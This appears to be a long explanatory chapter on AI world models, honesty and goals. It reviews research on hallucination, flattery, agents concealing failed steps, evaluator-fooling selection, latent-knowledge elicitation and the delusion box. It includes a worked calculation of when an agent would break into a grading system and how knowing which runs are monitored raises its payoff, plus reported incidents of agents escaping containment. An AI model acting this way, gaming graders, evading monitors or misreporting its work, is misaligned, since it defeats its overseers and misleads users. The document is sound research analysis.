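*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average, which is easier to measure in a real agent. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 and the agent must bet for or against it. Betting for it wins 80% of the time and betting against it wins 20%. If the agent wins 77.6% of the time, which is 3% below the best possible rate, it must be betting against the event 4% of the time. A low average failure rate therefore means few wrong bets on events with probabilities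 far from 0.5. It is much weaker evidence of correct bets on an event with a probability of 0.51, since an agent that always bet against it would lose only about 4% of its possible wins. In Nayebi's version, longer goals also can't fully make up for failures, because part of the permitted error depends only on the average failure rate.

None of these theorems shows that an agent uses its world model. A robot with an enormous table listing the right move for every goal and every history would satisfy the original theorem without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the information is in the policy. A neural network of realistic size could not store such a table, which makes it more plausible that the network computes its choices from something like a model. But this argument relies on limited memory and is not part of the proof.

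### When the agent can't see everything

Real agents see only part of their surroundings, and Richens and colleagues left open how this affects their result. Cifuentes proves that the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent in the proof only has to know which button to press. It then moves at random, which in this kind of environment eventually takes it to every state. The goal concerns hidden states, so the agent can achieve it without ever finding out that it has.

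Cifuentes points out that the result fails if we state goals in terms of what the agent observes. An agent that sees the same thing in every state could then perform perfectly without knowing anything about the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent were penalised for being slow, because random wandering would no longer be the best policy.

Nayebi's agents bet on observations, so they must be able to predict observations rather than hidden states. They also need memory. Suppose the robot visits two identical-looking wells, one that gives water 80% of the time and one that gives it 20% of the time, and can tell them apart only by the route it took. If it forgets the route, it has to bet the same way at both, and its average failure rate can't be lower than 37.5%. To do better, it must keep some internal record that distinguishes the two routes.

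A choice between betting for and against an event shows only whether the agent treats it as more likely than not. Nayebi recovers the probability itself by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning, much as we used an urn of red balls to find the prospector's credence in oil.

The agent needs to distinguish between histories only where its tasks test the difference, just as the frog's needs determined which pools it had to tell apart. This limits what we can infer about any capable system. Good performance at programming, for example, is evidence of an accurate model of programs and perhaps not of much else.

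The original theorem also assumes that the probabilities never change and that no mistake is permanent, and the extensions mostly keep these assumptions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a robot that could fall off a cliff, although such a robot would have even more reason to know where the cliff is.

### Causes and changed conditions

Agents may also have to cope with changes in the environment itself. Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, that any agent that can solve a decision task under a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. The agent could use that model to find a good policy for any other goal that concerns the same variables.

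An agent needs more knowledge to achieve its goals in a world that can change than to achieve many goals in a fixed one. Suppose a robot looks after a boiler with a pressure gauge. To achieve goals about the pressure and the gauge reading, it has to know how likely each combination of the two is after each action. Those probabilities can be the same whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle moves the pressure. The difference matters if someone jams the needle. A robot that knows the direction of causation will ignore the needle and keep watching for other signs of high pressure, while one that knows only the probabilities has no basis for deciding whether to do so.

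Even if an agent succeeded perfectly at every goal, we couldn't infer what it thinks would have happened if it had acted differently. Nayebi proves that such knowledge can't in general be recovered from how likely each action is to succeed. For example, the steep track and the gentle track might each work half the time. In one world, ice blocks both tracks or neither. In another, it always blocks exactly one. The robot can take only one track at a time, so it succeeds equally often in both worlds. But if it slips on the steep track, the gentle one would also have failed in the first world and would have worked in the second. The robot can be an excellent agent without knowing which world it is in.

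### When a more accurate model gives worse decisions

These theorems imply that an agent with enough goals must have an accurate model, but not that making a model more accurate will improve the agent. Engineers usually train a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then use it to choose actions that earn a high reward. In 2020 the roboticist Nathan Lambert and colleagues named the mismatch between these two aims "objective mismatch". In their experiments with simulated robots, more accurate models often didn't lead to higher rewards. The researchers could also alter a model so that it predicted about as well as before but controlled the robot much worse.

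A model can be accurate on average and still serve an agent badly, partly because training usually penalises errors by their size and frequency rather than by how much they harm the agent's performance. A robot's camera may show thousands of moving leaves and one thin cable. A model that predicts the leaves well but misses the cable can have a low average error, but the robot will trip. Planning makes errors worse because a planner, like any maximiser, tends to pick actions whose value it overestimates.

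One remedy is to include in the model only what planning needs. Suppose the gentle track leads to a sunny ridge with probability 0.3, a cloudy ridge with probability 0.2 and the valley otherwise. Either ridge is worth 10 to the robot and the valley is worth 0, so the track has an expected value of 5. The track has the same expected value under a model that is wrong about the weather, with probability 0.5 for the sunny ridge and 0 for the cloudy one. Christopher Grimm and colleagues called such models value-equivalent in 2020.

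DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero is the best-known success of this approach. It learned a model that predicted rewards, good moves and the value of positions, without having to reproduce the board or the screen. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi without the rules that AlphaZero had been given.

A value-equivalent model can fail when the task changes. If the robot now needs to charge its solar panels, only the sunny ridge is worth 10. The track is then worth 3, but the model still gives it a value of 5. Grimm and colleagues proved that as we require a model to give the right values for more policies and more ways of valuing states, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. This agrees with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. An agent with one task can plan with a distorted model, but each genuinely new task rules out some distortions.

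Engineers have not settled on one kind of model. Richens and colleagues cite both the Dreamer agents, which learn partly by reconstructing what they observe, and MuZero as successes of agents with explicit models. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) uses affordances (the actions a situation makes possible) to build partial world models from language models.

Another remedy is to train a predictor on the quality of the decisions it leads to. Suppose a delivery takes 20 minutes by one route and 30 by another. A forecast of 26 and 25 minutes is off by only 6 and 5, but a driver relying on it would choose the slower route. With a much less accurate forecast of 5 and 60 minutes, the driver would choose the faster one. Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed scoring a forecast by how much worse the resulting decision is than the best one, which here is ten minutes for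 the first forecast and zero for the second.

This score is hard to train on because small changes in the forecast usually leave the route unchanged but occasionally change it a lot. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore used a smoother approximation. In their tests, simple linear predictors trained this way tended to lead to better decisions than more flexible predictors trained for accuracy, even when the real relationship was far from linear. The gain comes mostly when a predictor is too simple to get everything right, since a perfect forecast would score perfectly by either measure.

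*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) adds a theorem about agents that predict the results of their options before choosing one. The agent calculates these predictions from information it already has, so they add no evidence. It therefore can't have a better chance of picking the best option than if it chose the one most likely to be best given that information. Suppose the information makes one option 60% likely to be best and the other 40%. Picking the first is right 60% of the time. An agent that uses a perfectly calibrated world model to imagine one possible future, and picks whichever option is best in that future, is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

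The theorem compares ways of deciding from the same information, not neural networks of the same size. A network may be unable to work out directly which option is best, and imagining the results of each option may help it use the information it already has, just as the prospector can gain from a calculation without collecting new evidence.

### Does predicting text require tracking the truth?

In the first stage of training, a language model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. The usual penalty is the logarithmic score for the word that came next. This score is proper, so training favours accurate credences about text, even when the text is false. If four in five writers who mention a goldfish's memory repeat the myth that it lasts three seconds, the best prediction gives the myth a probability of 0.8.

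Some critics, such as the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, conclude that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people came to track the truth in some areas. A language model may likewise track the truth in order to predict text. For example, knowing where cities are would help it predict how a teacher will mark a pupil's geography test.

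The clearest evidence comes from a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. But the moves in an Othello record always follow from the real position on the board. Ordinary text is much more loosely connected to the facts, so the result doesn't show how accurately a model trained on such text will represent the facts.

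Ramsey and Savage would have inferred a model's beliefs from its preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein don't try to, because they argue that a language model may not have preferences, that its behaviour is limited, and that we can't pay it for a good forecast. This is less of an obstacle now that companies use language models as agents for long tasks, since we can see how well such an agent chooses. Researchers can also read every number inside a model. They can train a probe, a separate and usually simple program that uses the model's internal activity as it processes a sentence to predict whether the sentence is true.

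To decide whether a probe has found something like belief, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the internal state mostly matches the truth on questions that the model's training should have equipped it to answer.
- Coherence: the state is consistent across related sentences. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence makes no difference.
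- Uniformity: the same internal code marks truth on every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model draws on the state in working out what to write.

Early probes show that accuracy isn't enough to establish that a probe detects truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but none of their sentences contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. Training the probes on other negated sentences didn't solve the problem. Collin Burns and colleagues had looked for a coherent state, but their method also proved fragile. Many properties other than truth are coherent, such as being true according to most Westerners, and they coincide with truth almost perfectly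 on a list of well-known facts.

Later work suggests that the probes were partly to blame for the trouble with negation. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues found that several models represent truth along one direction in their internal activity, and that a second direction reverses when a sentence is negated. A probe trained only on positive sentences picks up a mixture of the two. Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad reported in 2025 that models also have a distinct signal for statements that their training data could not show to be true or false, such as claims about invented places. A probe that sorts every sentence into true or false will misclassify these. The two findings make it more likely that language models track truth in some form, at least for simple factual sentences, but they don't establish this for disputed or complicated claims.

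Counting an internal state as a belief only when it is accurate risks circularity, because a model's beliefs would then be accurate by definition and we couldn't cite their accuracy as a discovery. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring instead that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, which would allow a model trained on falsehoods to have reasonable but false beliefs. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, would explain a model's success. They also hope that a probe that is accurate on settled questions will later reveal where a model is consistently mistaken. For that, the probe would have to work on sentences unlike those used to find it, and altering the internal state it measures would have to change what the model writes.

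## What do artificial agents learn when they are rewarded for something other than accuracy?

Even when a probe finds that a language model represents a fact correctly, the model may write something false about it, because training rewards its outputs and not the internal states that produce them. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further by rewarding whole answers or finished tasks. If they reward a false answer more than a true one, the model can learn to give the false answer without losing its accurate representation of the fact.

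*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes truthful answers from honest ones. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it states what the agent considers most likely. A surveyor with a faulty instrument may tell a prospector in good faith that a dry plot has oil, which is honest but not truthful. Another surveyor may think there is oil and tell her the plot is dry so that he can buy it cheaply. If the plot is in fact dry, his report is truthful but dishonest. A better instrument would correct the honest surveyor's mistakes, but it would only help the dishonest one cheat her more reliably.

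### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Confident, plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations.

They prove that learning to predict text leads to such errors even if the training text contains no falsehoods. The proof turns the model into a test of whether a statement is valid. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. The test accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. We try this out on a mixture, half of it true statements drawn from real text and half of it false statements picked at random. The theorem is that

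share of the model's statements that are false ≥ 2 × (error rate of the test) − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements the test accepts and the share of real text they make up. Training on text tends to make δ small. The test can go wrong in two ways:

- It may accept a false statement. The model then produces that statement with a probability above 1/E, although the statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the mixture. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's falsehoods as to the test's errors.
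- It may reject true statements. The model gives each of these a probability of at most 1/E, so at most V/E in total. But if δ is small, the model must give rejected statements about as much probability as they have in real text. Most of the remainder goes to false statements.

If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, a model has no evidence for any date and gives each one a probability of 1/365. One date is true and 364 are false. Because 1/365 is below the test's threshold of 1/364, the test rejects every date, including the true one, which makes up half of the mixture. The test's error rate is therefore ½ and δ is 0, so at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the dates the model gives must be false. A model that names a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365.

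The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how many never appear. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear constantly, and models rarely get them wrong. Other errors come from how a model represents text. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because language models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter.

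If a model has no evidence about a person's birthday, the right credence in each date is 1/365, and the logarithmic score used in training rewards the model for having that credence. The falsehood arises when the model draws one date from these credences and states it as fact. It could instead have said that it didn't know, without changing its credences.

### Why guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests that developers use discourage this. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If a model has a credence of p in its best answer, its expected score is p for giving that answer and 0 for saying "I don't know". Some answer must be right, so p is always above 0 and guessing always has the higher expected score, even when p is 1/365.

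Now suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above a credence of 0.5, a penalty of 3 above 0.75, and a penalty of 9 above 0.9. The prospector's threshold for drilling works the same way.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's figures using the formula.

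| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

The older model, o4-mini, has higher accuracy because it answers nearly every question, but it is wrong three times out of four. Any penalty above about 0.04 per wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

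Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by their scores on such tests, so the tests can favour guessing even if nobody trains a model on them directly. Special tests for hallucination exist, but a model that does better on one of them may still do worse on all the other tests.

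### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing tests but adding a penalty for errors and telling the model what the penalty is. They tried this with four models and a simple method of reducing hallucinations. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, compares its answers, and declines to answer if they disagree.

| | Right answers, ordinary test | The same, with the check | Score when told the penalty is 1 | The same, with the check |
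|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

On the ordinary test, the check reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer who cared about accuracy scores would not adopt it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for each error, the check improved every model's score. Stating the penalty also helped without the check. GPT-5's ordinary answers would have scored 0.05 under that penalty, but it scored 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty.

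However, when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They could have scored 0 by never answering, so they must have been too confident in many of their answers. A model that overestimates its reliability will guess too often even if it responds perfectly to the incentive.

The experiment gives good evidence that the new scoring would reward developers for reducing hallucinations. But it changed only the questions and how the models answered them, so it doesn't show how much models would improve if developers trained them with that scoring. Users also rarely say how serious a mistake would be, so a model that has learned to follow a stated penalty must still infer that a wrong maximum load for a lift matters more than a wrong expansion of an acronym.

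### Training on approval

Many questions have no answer key, so developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to produce the kind they choose. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which such training reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But people can only reward an answer for seeming right to them, and a model can seem right by being right, agreeing with them or being persuasive.

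Whether evaluators' mistakes teach a model to be dishonest depends on whether the model can predict them. Suppose engineers grade a model's verdicts on whether pieces of code work. If they misgrade one verdict in ten at random, they approve 90% of accurate verdicts and 10% of inaccurate ones, so the model still gets more approval by being accurate. But if they always miss a certain kind of bug, they will always approve the model for saying that code with that bug works, and never for saying that it doesn't.

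Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent will say what the evaluators believe instead of what it believes. A robustly capable agent is one that earns the highest possible expected reward however conditions change. No real model meets this standard, so the theorem shows the direction in which training pushes models but not how far a particular model will go. It also implies that greater ability won't solve the problem, since an agent needs an accurate picture of its evaluators to exploit their mistakes.

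Experiments have found that artificial agents can learn both to persuade and to flatter. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long passage and by 18 on programming problems.

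In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more, so training a model on their ratings would reward flattery.

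In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users excessively. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

### Selection by evaluators

People's judgements can also determine which systems get copied. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population of programs that design their own successors, while human evaluators decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. This allocation is the program's fitness. In one version of the model, fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and from deceiving the evaluators.

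Suppose capability can add up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 1. Perfectly capable, honest programs have a fitness of 10, but the highest possible fitness is 11, which a program can reach only if it is also as deceptive as possible. Harris proves that the population's average fitness approaches the maximum over time, so capability and deception must each approach their own maximum too, even if the reward for deception is small.

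The proof assumes, among other things, that fitness has an upper limit. It also assumes that each program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. Without a condition like the second, fitness might not rise at all, because a program may design successors worse than itself.

The conclusion depends most on the assumption that capability and deception are independent. If deceiving people reduced a program's capability, the fittest program might be only partly deceptive. If evaluators caught most deception and punished it, honest programs might be the fittest. The model also leaves out communication between programs and changes in how they behave in response to people. It therefore describes a danger without showing how likely it is.

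Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. This removes the advantage of deceiving human judges. But programs may still find ways to score well on the task without being useful, which is known as reward hacking.

### When the truth gets in the way of the task

For *AI-LIEDAR*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) wrote 60 scenarios in which telling the truth might lose an AI agent a sale, damage an organisation's reputation or hurt someone's feelings. The instructions gave the agent a goal, a damaging fact that the other party didn't know, a reason to lie and a reason not to. Six language models played the agent in a total of 2,160 simulated conversations, with GPT-4o as the other party.

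All six models were truthful less than half the time. Many of their untruthful responses were evasions or omissions, which Su and colleagues count as partial lies. The models tended either to tell the whole truth or to lie outright when selling something, and were more often vague in scenarios about reputation. Telling the models to put honesty first reduced lying but didn't stop it, and lowered their success at the goal by 15%. Telling GPT-4o that false information was the best way to succeed increased its outright lies by 40%.

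GPT-4o also judged the conversations, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges on 85% of a sample, so the evidence for the trade-off is reasonably good. But Su and colleagues chose scenarios in which honesty and success conflict, and their instructions pointed out the motive for lying, so we can't infer from the results how often a model lies in ordinary use.

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents whose instructions gave them no motive to deceive. They gave 11 models 200 ordinary tasks, such as answering a question from an attached document, and introduced faults, such as a broken file-reading tool or a download that did not exist. They counted an agent as deceptive if its final report implied success when the record of its actions showed a failure. An agent that guessed or made up data counted as honest if it disclosed this.

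When the agents couldn't open the file, Kimi-k2 failed to report the problem in 97.5% of tasks. GPT-4.1 did best, but still failed to do so in 27.5%. In another set of tasks, the folder also contained a readable file with a similar name, and GLM-4.5 silently answered from that wrong file 90% of the time. When a download was impossible, several models wrote a file themselves and presented it as the one the user had asked for. Models concealed problems more often when the task required a strict output format or had several stages, and instructions against concealment reduced it only slightly.

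These agents had received error messages, so they had information that something had failed. But the definition doesn't require intent to deceive, so an agent that loses track of an error message counts the same as one that hides it. The format also explains some of the concealment, since a multiple-choice answer leaves little room for reporting a broken tool. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

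Neither study traced the behaviour to a particular kind of training. Rewards for finished tasks are a plausible cause, because a user or grader who sees only the final report will reward a well-hidden failure as much as a success.

### Asking a system what it knows

Developers would like to get a capable system's honest opinion about things they can't check. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of getting it "eliciting latent knowledge". A fact is latent if the developers can't observe it directly.

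Suppose engineers train a system to say whether programs are correct. They use only programs simple enough for them to judge, and they never make a mistake. The system could earn full marks with either of these policies:

- Say whether the program is correct.
- Say whether an engineer would think it is correct.

Both policies give the same answers throughout training. They differ only later, when a program contains a bug too subtle for the engineers to find. A system that predicts what the engineers would say will then call the program correct, even if it has found the bug.

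Friedl and colleagues turn this into an impossibility theorem. Suppose the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some in another situation. Suppose also that the training method depends only on how agents behave, and does not favour some agents over others when all are robustly capable in training. Then the method may produce an agent that predicts its evaluators instead of an honest one.

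The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Real training methods favour some policies over others, such as those that are easier to learn, and this could produce either an honest agent or one that predicts its evaluators. Engineers might be able to tell the two apart with a probe that identifies the system's beliefs, even though both gave identical answers in training. The theorem doesn't cover such methods, but they depend on finding internal states that really are beliefs.

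Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that every question means the same to both. A very capable system might have concepts that its developers lack, which would make the problem harder.

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report her real credence, but only if someone learns the outcome and she still cares about her score. Users of a finished model don't reward its answers, and they often ask it questions because they have no other way to find out. Developers therefore need a model whose honesty in training carries over to situations where nobody can check its answers.

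When answers can be checked, rewarding true ones can also reward honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent's observations settle a question and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones.

### Which remedy fits which failure

An error of belief needs a different remedy from an error of reporting.

| Failure | Kind of error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned a rare fact | Belief | Let it look the fact up |
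| It overrates its chance of being right | Belief, about itself | Compare several of its answers; train it to judge its own reliability |
| It states a guess as a fact | Reporting | Penalise errors more than "I don't know" |
| It flatters users or repeats evaluators' mistakes | Reporting | Reward answers that have passed an independent check, not only approval |
| It hides a failed step | Reporting | Grade the record of its actions as well as its report |
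| It tells evaluators what they would believe about things they can't check | Reporting | Look for evidence in its internal states |

Developers need to know what kind of error an agent has made before they can choose a remedy. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same man, the inconsistency suggested that it had no settled belief to report. When an agent claims success even though its record contains an error message, the fault is in the reporting. Flattery is harder to classify, because a model that agrees with a user may be hiding its own view or may have taken the user's opinion as evidence. Asking the same question without mentioning the user's opinion helps show what the model would otherwise say.

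Fixing one kind of error can leave the other in place. With web search, a model could find many birthdays it never learned, but some birthdays aren't published anywhere, and a model that earns nothing for saying it doesn't know would still guess those. A heavy penalty for errors would stop the guessing without teaching the model any birthdays. More knowledge could even make a flattering model worse, because some of that knowledge would be about what its users like to hear.

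## Should artificial agents be built to pursue goals or only to find the truth?

Penalising errors and checking an agent's records give it more reason to be honest, but it still gives whichever answer scores highest. Some researchers would rather build systems that predict what will happen without preferring any outcome. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what it means for an artificial agent to have a goal.

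### Two pictures of an agent

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives two mathematical descriptions of an agent. In both, the agent has a world model, holds credences about the current state of the world and chooses a policy. The first describes an expected-utility maximiser.

The second picture, the active predictor, comes from neuroscience. Its goal is a probability distribution g, which gives a high probability to the observations it is meant to receive. Its "surprise" at an observation x is −ln g(x). It chooses the policy with the lowest score, where

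score = expected surprise − expected information about the state of the world

Levine describes a goal as "a prediction the agent works to make true". For example, suppose a creature's goal distribution gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. Its surprise is about 0.1 when it is warm and 2.3 when it is cold. If it has a 95% chance of being warm with a coat and 40% without, its expected surprise is about 0.2 with the coat and 1.4 without, so it puts the coat on.

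If we ignore the information term and define the utility of an observation as ln g(x), the active predictor is an expected-utility maximiser whose goals concern what it observes. The two approaches differ mainly in how the agent copes with limited computing power. With ten actions available at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible action sequences, and a utility maximiser has to find the best one. An active predictor approximates its credences with the closest distribution from a simpler family. It also values information directly, one step ahead, without working out how it will use the information.

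This second shortcut, choosing tests by information alone, can lead to mistakes. The seismic test reduces the entropy of the prospector's credence in oil by 0.24 on average and the soil test by 0.21, so an agent using the shortcut would always take the seismic test. But for the prospector with the cheaper rig, the seismic test is worth only 0.3, while the soil test is worth 4.2.

An active predictor also needs a goal separate from its expectations. If it used its predictions in place of that goal and only minimised surprise, its best policy would be to find a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens.

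Researchers can't tell what a trained system will pursue from whether it was designed to pursue goals or only to find the truth. Levine notes that an agent trained to earn a reward often doesn't seek that reward once conditions change, so researchers have to test what a model prefers.

### Do language models maximise expected utility?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They swapped the order of the options so that a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

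They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

This fit improved as models became larger. Several other tests gave similar results:

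- Circular preferences: the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Random answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time.
- Lotteries: the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This held even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the result of an election.
- Means and ends: in 20 simple scenarios, larger models valued intermediate situations more consistently according to where they were likely to lead.
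- Open questions: when asked, for example, which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

The result on cycles is impressive, because the models gave their answers in separate conversations and couldn't use earlier answers to stay consistent. But the method can't establish completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of it, but someone with a preferential gap, like Jane with her two careers, would also have to answer "A" or "B". A better test would add $100 to one option and check whether that settles the choice, which it didn't for Jane.

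How a question is asked can also affect the answer. In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested leading models' cultural preferences and found them unstable across formats. Similarly, Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives, but they say the same model may deny such a preference if asked directly.

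Larger models' choices about money over time also fit hyperbolic discounting better, a pattern that can make an agent reverse its plans. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1t if it has to wait t months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,400 in six months, which is worth $875 to it. But it prefers $1,400 in thirty months (worth $350) to $1,000 in twenty-four (worth $294). If it still discounts this way two years later, it will change its mind and take the $1,000. An agent wouldn't do this if it had a single stable utility function over what it receives and when.

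Coherent answers may not be evidence of a goal. Larger models' utilities also became more similar to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text. A system that predicted what a typical assistant would say could answer coherently without trying to bring about any of the outcomes. The test with open questions is some evidence against this possibility, but the models only named a choice in that test too. The experiments show that expected utility theory describes models' stated preferences better as the models get larger, but they provide much less evidence about what those models will do over a long task.

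### Why almost any goal makes information useful

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both would help them achieve it. Information is also useful for almost any goal, since Good's theorem on free information holds for any utility function. A company that wants to drill an oilfield and a campaigner who wants to stop it both have reason to find out where the oil is.

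This is an asset when the agent's goals are good ones, since an agent that wants to cure a disease will want to know how the disease works. But the theorem makes no exception for passwords, private messages or the answers to a test. Suppose a programming agent has a 60% chance of passing a hidden test by honest work, and a 95% chance if it breaks into the grading system and reads how the test is scored. Passing has a utility of 1, failing 0 and getting caught −2. If the chance of getting caught is q, breaking in has an expected utility of

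(1 − q) × 0.95 − 2q

This is higher than 0.6 if q is below about 12%, so the agent will break in unless its developers are likely enough to catch it.

Monitoring gives the agent a reason to find out which runs are monitored. If its developers monitor one run in five, and would certainly catch it in those runs, q is 20% and the agent works honestly. If it knew which runs they monitored, it would break in during the other four, and its average utility would rise from 0.6 to 0.88. An accurate belief about the monitoring would therefore make the agent less safe. Some models can already detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, according to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

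In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

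### The delusion box

An agent with a badly chosen goal may prefer false observations to true ones. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world, which the agent can program to change its observations in any way it likes. They compare four agents that plan in the same way but have different utility functions.

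| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal that arrives with its observations | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can by some distant time | Doesn't use it consistently |

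The reward-seeking agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be its credence that it does, and r the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, because the reward is 1 if the box works. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if we assume that the agent would earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

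P > Pr + 1 − P, or P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the agent uses the box once its credence is above two thirds.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If it would take ten steps to reach the goal honestly and three to produce the right observations with the box, it will use the box once its credence is above 2³/2¹⁰, or 1/128.

These agents don't have to deceive themselves. The reward-seeking agent can change its reward and leave its other observations alone, so it may still know exactly what is happening in the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they deliberately stop observing the world. The prediction-seeking agent shows that rewarding correct predictions may not produce a truth-seeking agent, because an agent can get more reward by making the world easier to predict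 than by understanding it.

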